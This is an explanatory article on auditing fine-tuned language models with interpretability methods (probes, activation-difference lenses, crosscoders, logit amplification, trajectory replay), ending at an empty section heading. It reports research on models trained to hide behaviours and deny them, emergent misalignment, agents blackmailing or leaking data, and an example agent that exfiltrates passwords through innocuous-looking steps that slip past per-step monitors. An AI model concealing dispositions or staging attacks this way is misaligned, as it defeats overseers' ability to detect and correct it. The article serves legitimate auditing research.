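# Auditing fine-tuned models across dialogues and agent runs with interpretability tools

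## What is being audited, and why one reply is not enough

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually make one in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they train those weights further, on a smaller set of chosen examples or with rewards, to make the model follow instructions or operate a web browser, for example. Auditing a fine-tuned model means looking for dispositions that fine-tuning produced and that the developers did not intend or do not know about. An auditor can read what the model writes, or use interpretability tools to measure the numbers the model computes as it writes.

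Fine-tuning on harmless data can still produce a harmful model. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on harmless demonstrations of web navigation. Its success rate on ordinary web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%. On a separate set of harmful web tasks, the share it completed rose from 23.8% to 61.9%, and its refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 7.9%. Two other open models in the same experiment also completed far more harmful tasks after training, but their refusal rates on those tasks, which were already low, rose slightly. So the models probably completed more harmful tasks partly because training made them better at using a browser.

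A stranger result is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task induces misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies measure it with the small set of questions from the original experiment, and that the rates they get depend on those questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for a bad answer. In their tests of 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways.

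### Adapters and model organisms

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so researchers often train an adapter instead. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, then with the adapter its output is

y = Wx + BAx

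where A and B are two thin matrices. A squeezes the input down to r numbers and B expands those r numbers back to full size; r is the rank of the adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 there are 16.8 million weights in W, while a rank-64 adapter has about 524,000, or 3% as many. With lower ranks, and adapters on fewer matrices, the saving grows: for GPT-3 it reached a factor of 10,000.

*BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing before training. After training, developers can merge it into the weights as W + BA. An auditor who has the adapter as a separate file can remove it to restore the reference model, the model before the fine-tuning under audit, and compare that with the fine-tuned model. If the auditor has only the merged weights, they must get the original weights from somewhere else.

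To find out whether an auditing tool works, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known trait. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest public collection used here, *AuditBench*, which contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They trained rank-64 adapters on example conversations that display the behaviour or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained a second adapter to teach the models not to admit to the behaviour when questioned.

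An organism's behaviour may be less "known" than that definition suggests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested thirteen AuditBench organisms against preregistered criteria. To pass, an organism had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over an unmodified Qwen3-14B had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven passed. A failure may only mean that the trait is weak or the trigger prompts are poor, but when a tool finds nothing in a model that failed, the problem may be the organism rather than the tool.

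### Activations and probes

As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector for each token, a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. They often take only the vector at the last token, because the model generates the next token from that position and the vector there can contain information from all the earlier text.

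A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from an activation. The standard linear one is

g(h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w a list of learned weights of the same length, b a learned constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and that training had produced w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and b = −1. For h = (1.5, 0.4, 1.0) the sum is 1.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.2, and the probe's output is 0.77. For h = (0.5, 1.0, 0.25) the sum is −0.8 and the output 0.31. If the property is "this request is harmful", the first case looks harmful to the probe and the second does not.

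Researchers find w and b by collecting activations from texts they have labelled, then adjusting the two until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible, without changing the language model. A probe that works on new texts shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

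### How good is a probe?

Take ten requests, four of them harmful, and sort them by a probe's score.

| Case | Probe score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | harmful |
| 2 | 0.88 | harmful |
| 3 | 0.81 | harmless |
| 4 | 0.74 | harmful |
| 5 | 0.62 | harmless |
| 6 | 0.55 | harmless |
| 7 | 0.43 | harmful |
| 8 | 0.30 | harmless |
| 9 | 0.21 | harmless |
| 10 | 0.08 | harmless |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Pairing each of the four harmful cases with each of the six harmless ones gives 24 pairs. Cases 1 and 2 each outscore all six harmless cases, case 4 outscores five and case 7 outscores three, so the harmful case scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

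AUROC describes the ranking, but a working monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. With the threshold at 0.7, the monitor flags cases 1 to 4. It catches three of the four harmful cases, a detection rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the six harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 17%. Lowering the threshold to about 0.4 also catches case 7 but raises the false-alarm rate to 50%, while the AUROC stays at 0.83.

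None of these numbers depends on how common harmful cases are, although their frequency matters a great deal in practice. At the 0.7 threshold, three out of four alarms in the table are genuine. If the same monitor were run on four harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, it would catch three of the harmful requests and raise about 167 false alarms.

### From one reply to a trajectory

In a single-turn exchange there is an input x and an output a, and nothing else. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act through tools: it can run shell commands, edit files or search the web, and it sees what comes back. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, give a formal definition of how such a run proceeds. The history c starts as the task:

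c₀ = (x)

At each step t the model draws an action from the history so far, the environment returns an observation, and the program appends both:

aₜ ~ P_agent(· | cₜ₋₁)

oₜ ~ P_env(· | cₜ₋₁, aₜ)

cₜ = (cₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ)

The whole sequence (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …) is the trajectory, and one round of action and observation is a step. A conversation fits the same scheme if the user's next message is treated as the observation. Each message in a conversation is a turn.

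Luo and colleagues use a script to illustrate the problem with judging an agent's steps one at a time. In a version of their example with some details filled in, an agent creates an empty file called cleanup.sh and makes it executable. Programmers do this routinely, so a monitor that flagged it would be useless. Several steps later, the agent writes a command into the file that copies the user's passwords to an outside server. Finally, it schedules cleanup.sh to run every night, which also looks routine on its own. The first two actions could appear word for word in an innocent run, and they are part of an attack here only because of what the agent does with the file afterwards.

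Ordinary mistakes are similarly spread out. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) examined 1,000 agent trajectories step by step and found correct and incorrect steps mixed together in both successful and failed runs. The failed runs had a higher proportion of incorrect steps, so one fatal error did not account for the failures.

Internal measurement may help here because the activation that a probe reads before action aₜ depends on the entire history cₜ₋₁. Two identical commands can therefore have different activations if they follow different histories. If the model has computed something like an intention to fill the script later, a probe could in principle detect it when the model creates the empty file, but experiments are needed to test this.

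### What changes after the first turn

An auditor who tests single prompts writes the whole input. From the second turn on, the input also includes the model's own earlier output, with any mistake, promise or role the model has taken on. Even harmless earlier turns affect later answers. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) gave models the same self-contained requests twice, once alone and once after several related turns, and had a judge model pick the better answer. GPT-5 Chat's later answers won 40.2% of the time against its own single-turn answers, and nine of the ten models scored below 50%. The judge assessed chat quality, not safety. The earlier replies also came from an older GPT-4 model, so the experiment shows the effect of a longer context but not how much worse or better a model does when the context contains its own earlier replies.

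The environment also determines which actions are open to the model, and a disposition that is hidden in chat may appear once the model has tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that one model refused 58% of harmful requests in chat format and 3% of the same requests in agent format. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found the same kind of gap in five models. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Command R's low figure makes it look safer than it is, since it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison is also imperfect because the prompts in the tool condition mention the tools by name, so the two conditions differ in wording as well as in the available actions.

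Gupta and colleagues then computed a "refusal direction" for each model by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. This direction serves as the w of a probe. With tools present, activation along it fell in four of the five models, and lower values predicted unsafe calls in all five, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.86. But a signal can predict behavior well and still be a small part of its cause. When they restored the activation to its chat value, 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls went away, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all.

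Fine-tuning can also produce dispositions that depend on the setting. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained on synthetic tool-use trajectories and then tested in scenarios where they could leak information or blackmail someone. Even a model trained on directly generated benign trajectories showed such behaviour at a rate of 15.5%, well above the rate for the model before fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the misalignment appears only in specific settings, so an audit that relies on a list of general questions could miss it.

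Failures also add up over repeated requests. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) is a benchmark of dialogues with one opening request and two follow-ups. The best agent resolved 69.6% of individual requests but completed 39.8% of full dialogues. Repetition is enough to explain most of that drop, since three independent tries at 69.6% would all succeed about 34% of the time. All nine models also did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request, though follow-ups that depend on context may simply be harder. Every extra step gives the agent another chance to do harm and a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm, so an error rate that looks small on single prompts can become unworkable over a run.

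Runs are long enough for this to matter. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 real coding sessions up to September 2026, with 1,996,558 tool calls, or about 110 per session. Very long sessions may pull that average up, and the developers were early adopters who chose to share their logs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that a typical session with its own coding agent is shorter, with about four user prompts and around ten actions after each. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, gives leading models "time horizons" of many hours, but it defines these by how long a task takes a human expert, not by how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than the expert on the tasks they complete.

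### Three conditions for a relevant experiment

An experiment is fully relevant to auditing fine-tuned models in long interactions if researchers study the effects of fine-tuning on a model, test that model over many turns or steps, and measure something inside it during the test.

Most experiments meet one or two of these. Domingues and colleagues study fine-tuned models only through their answers. Gupta and colleagues measure activations, but in off-the-shelf models and without an agent loop. Luo and colleagues read activations at every step of an agent's run and report high accuracy, but in models that nobody had fine-tuned for the purpose. Hahm and colleagues come closer. They fine-tuned web agents and trained probes on their activations, but used the probes to explain why a protective phrase at the start of a reply restores refusals, not to discover what the fine-tuning had done. In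 AuditBench, a second language model questions each organism over many turns. Some of its tools read activations, but from fifty generic prompts rather than from the conversation itself.

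## Finding what fine-tuning changed, on single prompts

A model diff compares a fine-tuned model with its reference model. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so researchers expect it to change only a limited part of the model, and they hope to understand that change without understanding the whole network. They can compare the two models' activations, weights or outputs. Most experiments in this section measure the fine-tuned model's internals, but only while it reads short texts or answers single prompts.

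### The Activation Difference Lens

The simplest way to compare activations is to subtract them. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each fine-tuned model and its reference model on the same text and took the difference at the middle layer. At token position j it is

δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(reference)

The text came from a general pretraining corpus and was unrelated to the fine-tuning. The researchers used the first five tokens of each of 10,000 samples and averaged the differences separately at each position.

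Averaging removes whatever varies from text to text. Suppose activations had three numbers, and the differences on three texts were (0.9, 0.1, −0.2), (1.1, −0.3, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.2, 0.1). Their average is (1.0, 0, 0). The second and third numbers cancel out, while the first remains because fine-tuning raised it on every text. The researchers call their method for interpreting this average the Activation Difference Lens.

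People can't read an average difference directly, so the next step is to turn it into words. A language model normally multiplies the last layer's activation by an "unembedding" matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and uses these scores to choose the next token. The logit lens multiplies the average difference by the same matrix instead, and the highest-scoring tokens hint at what the difference represents.

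Patchscope also uses the model's remaining layers. The researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, they replace the middle-layer activation with a scaled copy of the average difference, then record which tokens the model predicts next. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to produce a word for whatever the inserted vector represents. Words from the prompt can also appear in the results, so the researchers use three different prompts and keep only the tokens that rank high with all of them.

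Patchscope produced "Culinary" and "masterful" for a model trained on false baking advice, and "stocks", "investments" and "high" for one trained on risky financial advice. Another language model judged between 20% and 80% of the top twenty tokens at the most informative position to be relevant to the fine-tuning. That judge had a description of the fine-tuning, which a real auditor would not have.

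The researchers also used the average difference for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations as it writes. They added it at every token and searched for the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered financial model promoted high-growth stocks. Across the organisms, steered answers resembled the fine-tuning data much more closely than unsteered ones did.

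### An agent that uses the lens

People who know the training data will easily see hints of it in a list of tokens. The researchers therefore used an agent based on GPT-5 that had no information about the training. They gave it the top tokens from both decoding methods, plus one steered and one unsteered answer to each of twenty chat prompts. The agent could then send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning had been for. Another language model, which had the true answer and a rubric, graded the description from 1 to 5. For comparison, a black-box agent received ordinary answers to the same twenty prompts and could question both models, but it had no results from the lens.

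They tested 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact from invented documents, such as that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban they actually rejected. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice and become broadly misaligned. Six played a game of giving hints about a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences with no visible connection to cats, an effect called subliminal learning.

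| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens and five prompts, the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 30 of the 33 organisms. A black-box agent with ten times as many prompts did far worse. The advantage remained when the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and tried other graders.

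A grade of 2 is easy to reach, however. For the misaligned organisms, an agent could get it by naming the topic, such as medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. The agent reliably detected the bad data or the strange behaviour from the lens results alone in only three of these six organisms. An auditor would need to know more than the topic, since a company might have good reasons to fine-tune a model on medical text. The false-fact organisms also make up most of the sample, and the topic is most of what there is to find in them.

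The agent could hold only single-turn conversations with the models, so it could ask a question and compare the two answers. It could not challenge an answer or check whether a model that behaved well at first would still do so on the third request. The agent's 91% score for identifying training data therefore does not measure how well it could find a disposition that develops during a conversation.

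The method may still work for auditors who cannot get the exact reference model. The researchers repeated the test on ten false-fact organisms, comparing each with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model it was made from. The difference then also included everything chat training had changed, but the agent's grades were about the same.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by representing "baking" all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they removed the average difference δ̄ from the fine-tuned model's activations as it read. They replaced each activation h(fine-tuned) with

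h′ = P h(reference) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P keeps the part of a vector along δ̄, and I − P keeps everything else. The new activation therefore matches the reference model in that one direction and the fine-tuned model in all others. In all three models tested, this replacement worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents. In two of them it also improved predictions of ordinary text, as expected if the constant shift were overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing almost any direction did some damage, so the result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

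If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in up to 80,000 samples of unrelated web text. Even one web sample for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. A model that represents "baking" all the time probably makes worse predictions on the half of the training data that is about something else, so training leads it to represent baking only when the text is about baking. That change mostly disappears when averaged over unrelated text.

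The organisms also learned the false facts less well when the researchers diluted the data. This effect was large in Llama 3.2 1B, so the trace may have faded there partly because there was less to find. In the other two models the effect was much smaller but the trace still faded, so a model can hold a belief that the lens has trouble finding.

Broader fine-tuning also left weaker traces. The researchers found no clear trace of chat training when they compared three pretrained models with their ordinary chat versions, and only faint traces in models adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. So narrow organisms are probably an easier test than the models auditors will meet in practice, and a tool that performs well on them may do much worse on a model trained on varied data. The researchers recommend mixing as much unrelated data into an organism's training as possible without losing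 the trait.

### Crosscoders

The lens produces one vector per position, so if fine-tuning changed several things, that vector mixes them together. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate them. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of directions called features or latents. It has many more features than the activation has numbers, but only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as "the user is asking for medical advice".

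A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a version of this for two models. It reads both models' activations on the same text and produces a single list of feature strengths fⱼ. It then reconstructs each model's activation from that list:

h(reference) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(reference) + b(reference)

h(fine-tuned) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(fine-tuned) + b(fine-tuned)

The strengths are common to both models, but each feature has a separate direction dⱼ for each model, and b is a constant. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model, its direction for the reference model should shrink towards zero. Researchers can therefore look for new features by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

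Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖dⱼ(fine-tuned)‖ − ‖dⱼ(reference)‖) / max(‖dⱼ(fine-tuned)‖, ‖dⱼ(reference)‖))

If the lengths are equal, Δ is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If the length is 2.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the reference model, Δ is 0.975 and the feature appears to be new.

It may not be. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the usual training method creates false discoveries. To keep most features inactive, it adds a penalty for each feature:

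fⱼ × (‖dⱼ(reference)‖ + ‖dⱼ(fine-tuned)‖)

Suppose a concept is present in both models but weaker in the reference model. Keeping a small direction for the concept in the reference model improves the reconstruction slightly but adds to the penalty. If the added penalty outweighs the improvement, training pushes that direction to zero, and the concept looks new even though both models have it. The paper calls this complete shrinkage.

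The other error, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is no higher for two duplicate features than for one shared feature. Suppose a concept's direction has length 1 in both models and the concept is active at strength 2. One shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1, which is also 4. The crosscoder may therefore learn two features for the same concept, and each will look as if it belonged to only one model.

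To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly new feature they would need to add to best fit the reference model's activations. They divided this by the corresponding amount for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. They could also tell the two errors apart by applying the same test separately to the part of the activation that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed.

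They tried this on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Many of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder classified as unique to the chat model failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts. This crosscoder had almost none of these errors. Its chat-only features included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

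### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning may change a model only a little, far less than chat training does. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct the activations of both models, and most of these are the same in both, so it uses its few active features to represent what the models share. The small difference that an auditor wants to find barely affects the training loss.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to reward the crosscoder for predicting the difference itself. They reserved 20% of the features for what the models have in common and left the other 80% for what fine-tuning changed. If z_Δ stands for the strengths of that second group, D(fine-tuned) and D(reference) for its directions in the two models, and Δ for the difference between the two activations, the additional loss is

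L_Δ = ‖Δ − (D(fine-tuned) − D(reference)) z_Δ‖²

This term excludes the shared features, so they cannot account for the difference. The researchers also generated text in which the difference was likely to show, by having the reference model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all the answers.

They tested the method on ten organisms of the same four kinds as in the lens study. In all ten, it found at least one feature that was most active on relevant text and changed the relevant behaviour when steered. An earlier crosscoder with reserved features succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on the setting and which of the paper's counts one uses.

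In the baking organism, strengthening one feature caused oven temperatures to appear in replies to unrelated questions. More surprisingly, strengthening the same feature also affected the reference model, whose replies began to affirm that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. In the misaligned organisms, one feature raised or lowered harmful behaviour and another controlled refusal. In the model with a preference for cats, steering was weak and inconsistent except when the prompt asked about favourite animals.

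The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but it counts an organism as a "false positive" when a method finds nothing useful in it, which most people would call a miss. A test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence about false alarms. The features' directions had almost equal lengths in the two copies, and none stood out as new. But an auditor will rarely compare identical models. A harder test would use a model with harmless fine-tuning, where there are real differences to find but none of them matters.

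By default, the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Kassem and colleagues say that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively. A language model that saw the features' strongest examples and two steered answers could identify the fine-tuning about as well as the lens agent. The exception was the preference for cats, which the lens agent identified better. All ten organisms were narrow, though, so the perfect score warrants the same caution as the 91%.

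### Comparing weights and outputs

Auditors can also compare weights, for which they need no text at all. If W is a weight matrix in the reference model and W′ the same matrix after fine-tuning, the change is ΔW = W′ − W. Singular value decomposition writes any such matrix as a sum of simple pieces, from the largest to the smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, u, to the output, with the singular value σ setting the strength. Truncation keeps the first few pieces and discards the rest. If the singular values are 8, 3 and 1, their squares are 64, 9 and 1, so the first piece accounts for 64/74, or 86%, of the squared size of the change. An auditor can add only the largest pieces to the reference model and test whether the suspicious behaviour appears. If it does,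 the auditor has far fewer directions to interpret.

How much truncation helps depends on the fine-tuning. A LoRA adapter of rank r has at most r pieces per matrix. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that rank-1 adapters can produce emergent misalignment, and these have only one piece per matrix, so there is nothing to truncate. Size is also an imperfect guide to a piece's importance. A piece has an effect only when an input points in its direction v, so a small piece that responds to one rare trigger could matter more than a large one that slightly changes the model's style.

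Output-level methods compare logits, the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. Diff Mining does this over a large amount of ordinary text. It collects the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most and finds the ones that recur. This produces a word list similar to Patchscope's, but the auditor doesn't need access to activations.

Logit-difference amplification exaggerates the change as the model writes. At each token, it computes

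logits(amplified) = logits(fine-tuned) + α × (logits(fine-tuned) − logits(reference))

and samples the next token from the result. Aranguri and McGrath proposed it in 2025 as a way to bring out rare, unwanted behaviour. Suppose that the next token decides whether a model complies with a harmful request, and that the chance of complying is 1 in 10,000 in the reference model and 1 in 100 in the fine-tuned one. An auditor would need about a hundred samples to see it once. On the scale of logits, fine-tuning has raised compliance by about 4.6. With α = 1, amplification raises it by another 4.6, and the chance becomes about 50%.

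Auditors still have to confirm anything they find through amplification in the fine-tuned model, because that is the model people will use. Amplification also exaggerates harmless changes, such as a new tone or format. But it computes the difference between the models before and after fine-tuning afresh at every token, from all the preceding text, rather than averaging over texts. An auditor could therefore in principle use it late in a conversation, provided the conversation has reached a point where the two models differ.

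### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case in which researchers have used SAEs to explain what fine-tuning did. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's SAE features before and after fine-tuning on data that was bad in a narrow way, and examined around a thousand of those that had changed most. Some were "persona" features, which represent kinds of character. Steering with one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, could increase or decrease the misalignment. The researchers' explanation is that the model had already learned to represent such characters from text about them in its pretraining data, and that fine-tuning made this representation more active.

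In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and a second copy on good advice in the same field, then compared the two. Both copies had shifted toward the same topic, such as medicine, so the topic cancelled out and the difference came from the bad advice. This avoids the lens's problem of finding the топic of the training instead of the disposition. However, an auditor with only one fine-tuned model would need to know the topic and then train the well-behaved copy themselves.

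The misaligned copies gave misaligned answers 16.67% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the field, while the well-trained copies almost never did. A language model judged thirty answers to each of eight open-ended questions, so these rates depend on the questions and cut-offs, the same dependence that Domingues and colleagues criticised.

To find the internal change, Vetter and colleagues measured each feature's average activation over 44 prompts. Only 7% to 27% of features shifted at all under either kind of fine-tuning, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. Most of the 200 features that rose or fell the most were unrelated to alignment and tracked things like formatting or prompt structure. The rest followed the same pattern in all four models. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play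 rose, while features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant fell.

The researchers picked 126 promising features by hand and steered the well-behaved models with each one. About 20% of them caused misalignment, while randomly chosen features from the same top-200 lists almost never did. The strongest feature, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more than fine-tuning had. Steering could also reduce misalignment. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67%.

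The size of a feature's shift did not predict how much misalignment it could cause, which makes the search harder to automate. An auditor who looked only at the biggest changes would spend much of their time on irrelevant ones. The researchers found the important features by reading feature descriptions with misalignment already in mind, but auditors can't be sure what to look for in a real audit.

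They also searched a million web documents for the texts that most activated the harmful features. Many described villains, domination or manipulation, which fits the idea that the personas come from pretraining. But fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, even when the researchers turned them into prompts and responses. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts and responses based on the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.42% in Gemma 3. So an auditor cannot judge a training set just by checking for unpleasant material, because the form of the examples, or something about model-written text, also matters.

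### What an average over short texts can miss

The difference between the two models' activations in some context c can be split into two parts:

δ(c) = m + s(c)

Here m is the average difference over the texts the auditor chose, and s(c) is the part specific to context c. The Activation Difference Lens measures m. In the emergent misalignment work, the feature ranking also uses an average, taken over prompts designed to elicit bad behaviour.

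If a trait shifts an activation by 10 units in only one text out of 10,000, it adds 0.001 to the average. A constant shift of 0.5 adds 500 times as much, though it is only a twentieth as large as the rare shift. A trait that appears only after several turns may add nothing. For example, if a model starts to agree with false claims only after a user has objected three times, none of the 10,000 text openings will contain the trigger.

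Crosscoders are less limited in this way because a feature can be active in some contexts and not in others, but they can learn features only from the contexts in their training data. To bring out differences, Delta-Crosscoder uses single prompts with single answers, and no sequence is longer than 1,024 tokens. A comparison of weights includes the cause of a trait that appears in later turns, since the weights are the same at every turn, but it doesn't show when the trait will appear.

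None of these experiments tested whether the methods miss traits that appear only in later turns. Such a trait could still leave a constant trace if its training data were narrow enough. If every training conversation were about tax advice, for instance, the lens might well find "tax" in the first five tokens, even if the bad behaviour began only in the fourth turn. An auditor would then know which subject to ask about, but would still have to hold the conversation to find out what the model does.

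## Comparing two models over whole trajectories

Suppose an auditor holds the same conversation with both models, or gives both the same task and lets them run as agents. At the first step they read the same text, so any difference between their activations comes from the change in weights. If one model then opens a file and the other runs a test, they read different text from the second step on, and a model's activations depend heavily on what it reads. If a probe scores higher in the fine-tuned model at step 30, fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents a given situation. It may also have led the model into a situation where the reference model would have scored just as high.

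Two separate runs share little text beyond the task description. The Activation Difference Lens and crosscoders avoid this problem because they compare the two models on the same text.

If two models choose different actions at only 5% of steps, the chance that they are still on the same path after 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. In conversations, the difference can show within a few turns. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a reply. The classifiers were right 59% of the time on second-turn replies and 85% on fourth-turn replies. The models were unrelated, so a fine-tuned model and its reference would probably drift apart more slowly.

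### Replaying each model's run through the other

Replay means giving one model a trajectory that another model produced and recording its activations as it processes the text. The model generates nothing and no tools run, so replay takes little compute and is safe even if the original run did damage.

Let F be the fine-tuned model, R the reference model, and c_F and c_R the histories that each produced on the same task. If both models read both histories, the auditor has four measurements and can split the difference between the two runs:

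h_F(c_F) − h_R(c_R) = [h_F(c_R) − h_R(c_R)] + [h_F(c_F) − h_F(c_R)]

Only the weights differ in the first bracket, and only the text differs in the second. The equation always holds because h_F(c_R) appears once with each sign and cancels.

As an illustration, here are some invented scores from a probe for harmful intent:

| | Reading R's run | Reading F's run |
|---|---|---|
| R (reference) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
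| F (fine-tuned) | 0.35 | 0.70 |

An auditor who compared only the two original runs would see 0.70 for F and 0.20 for R, a difference of 0.50. When replayed on R's run, F scores 0.15 higher than R. F scores another 0.35 higher on its own run. So in this split, 30% of the difference comes from the weights and 70% from the path.

The auditor could equally well have changed the text first and the weights second:

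h_F(c_F) − h_R(c_R) = [h_F(c_F) − h_R(c_F)] + [h_R(c_F) − h_R(c_R)]

Now the weights account for 0.20 and the path for 0.30. The two splits differ by an interaction of 0.05, meaning the change in weights has a slightly larger effect on F's text than on R's. Neither order is the correct one, so an auditor should report both splits. If the interaction is large, a single figure for "the effect of the weights" would mean little.

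This arithmetic works better with the probe's raw sum, w·h + b, than with its final output, because the sigmoid compresses changes near 0 and 1 and can create an interaction that isn't in the activations. The auditor also has to check that the probe works on both models. If fine-tuning has moved the direction the probe reads, the probe could miss the property in F even when F represents it strongly.

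An auditor can also measure the weights bracket more precisely than the path bracket. For the weights, the auditor can subtract activations token by token, but the path has no matching tokens, so the auditor has to average over a run or pick comparable moments in it. *REVEAL* (2026), which replays written traces of frontier models through another model, reads activations at four fixed points in each cycle: the end of the previous response, the end of the new input, and the start and end of the current response. Subtracting the first reading from the second gives the change in activation over the new input. *REVEAL* uses these readings to build steering vectors, but the same points could help an auditor line up two runs of different lengths.

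An auditor needs several runs of each model per task, because models generate text partly at random and even two runs of the same model diverge. These should include pairs of runs by R alone, to show how much paths can differ by chance. The auditor should also compare F and R on the same tasks. *Taxi* (2026) compared the behaviour of agents as they investigated possible security flaws in code. Two different models working on the same flaw had an average similarity of 0.58, while one model working on two different flaws had 0.29, barely more than the 0.23 for unrelated runs. If F and R ran on different mixtures of tasks, the tasks could easily account for more of the difference than the fine-tuning.

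### What replay cannot show

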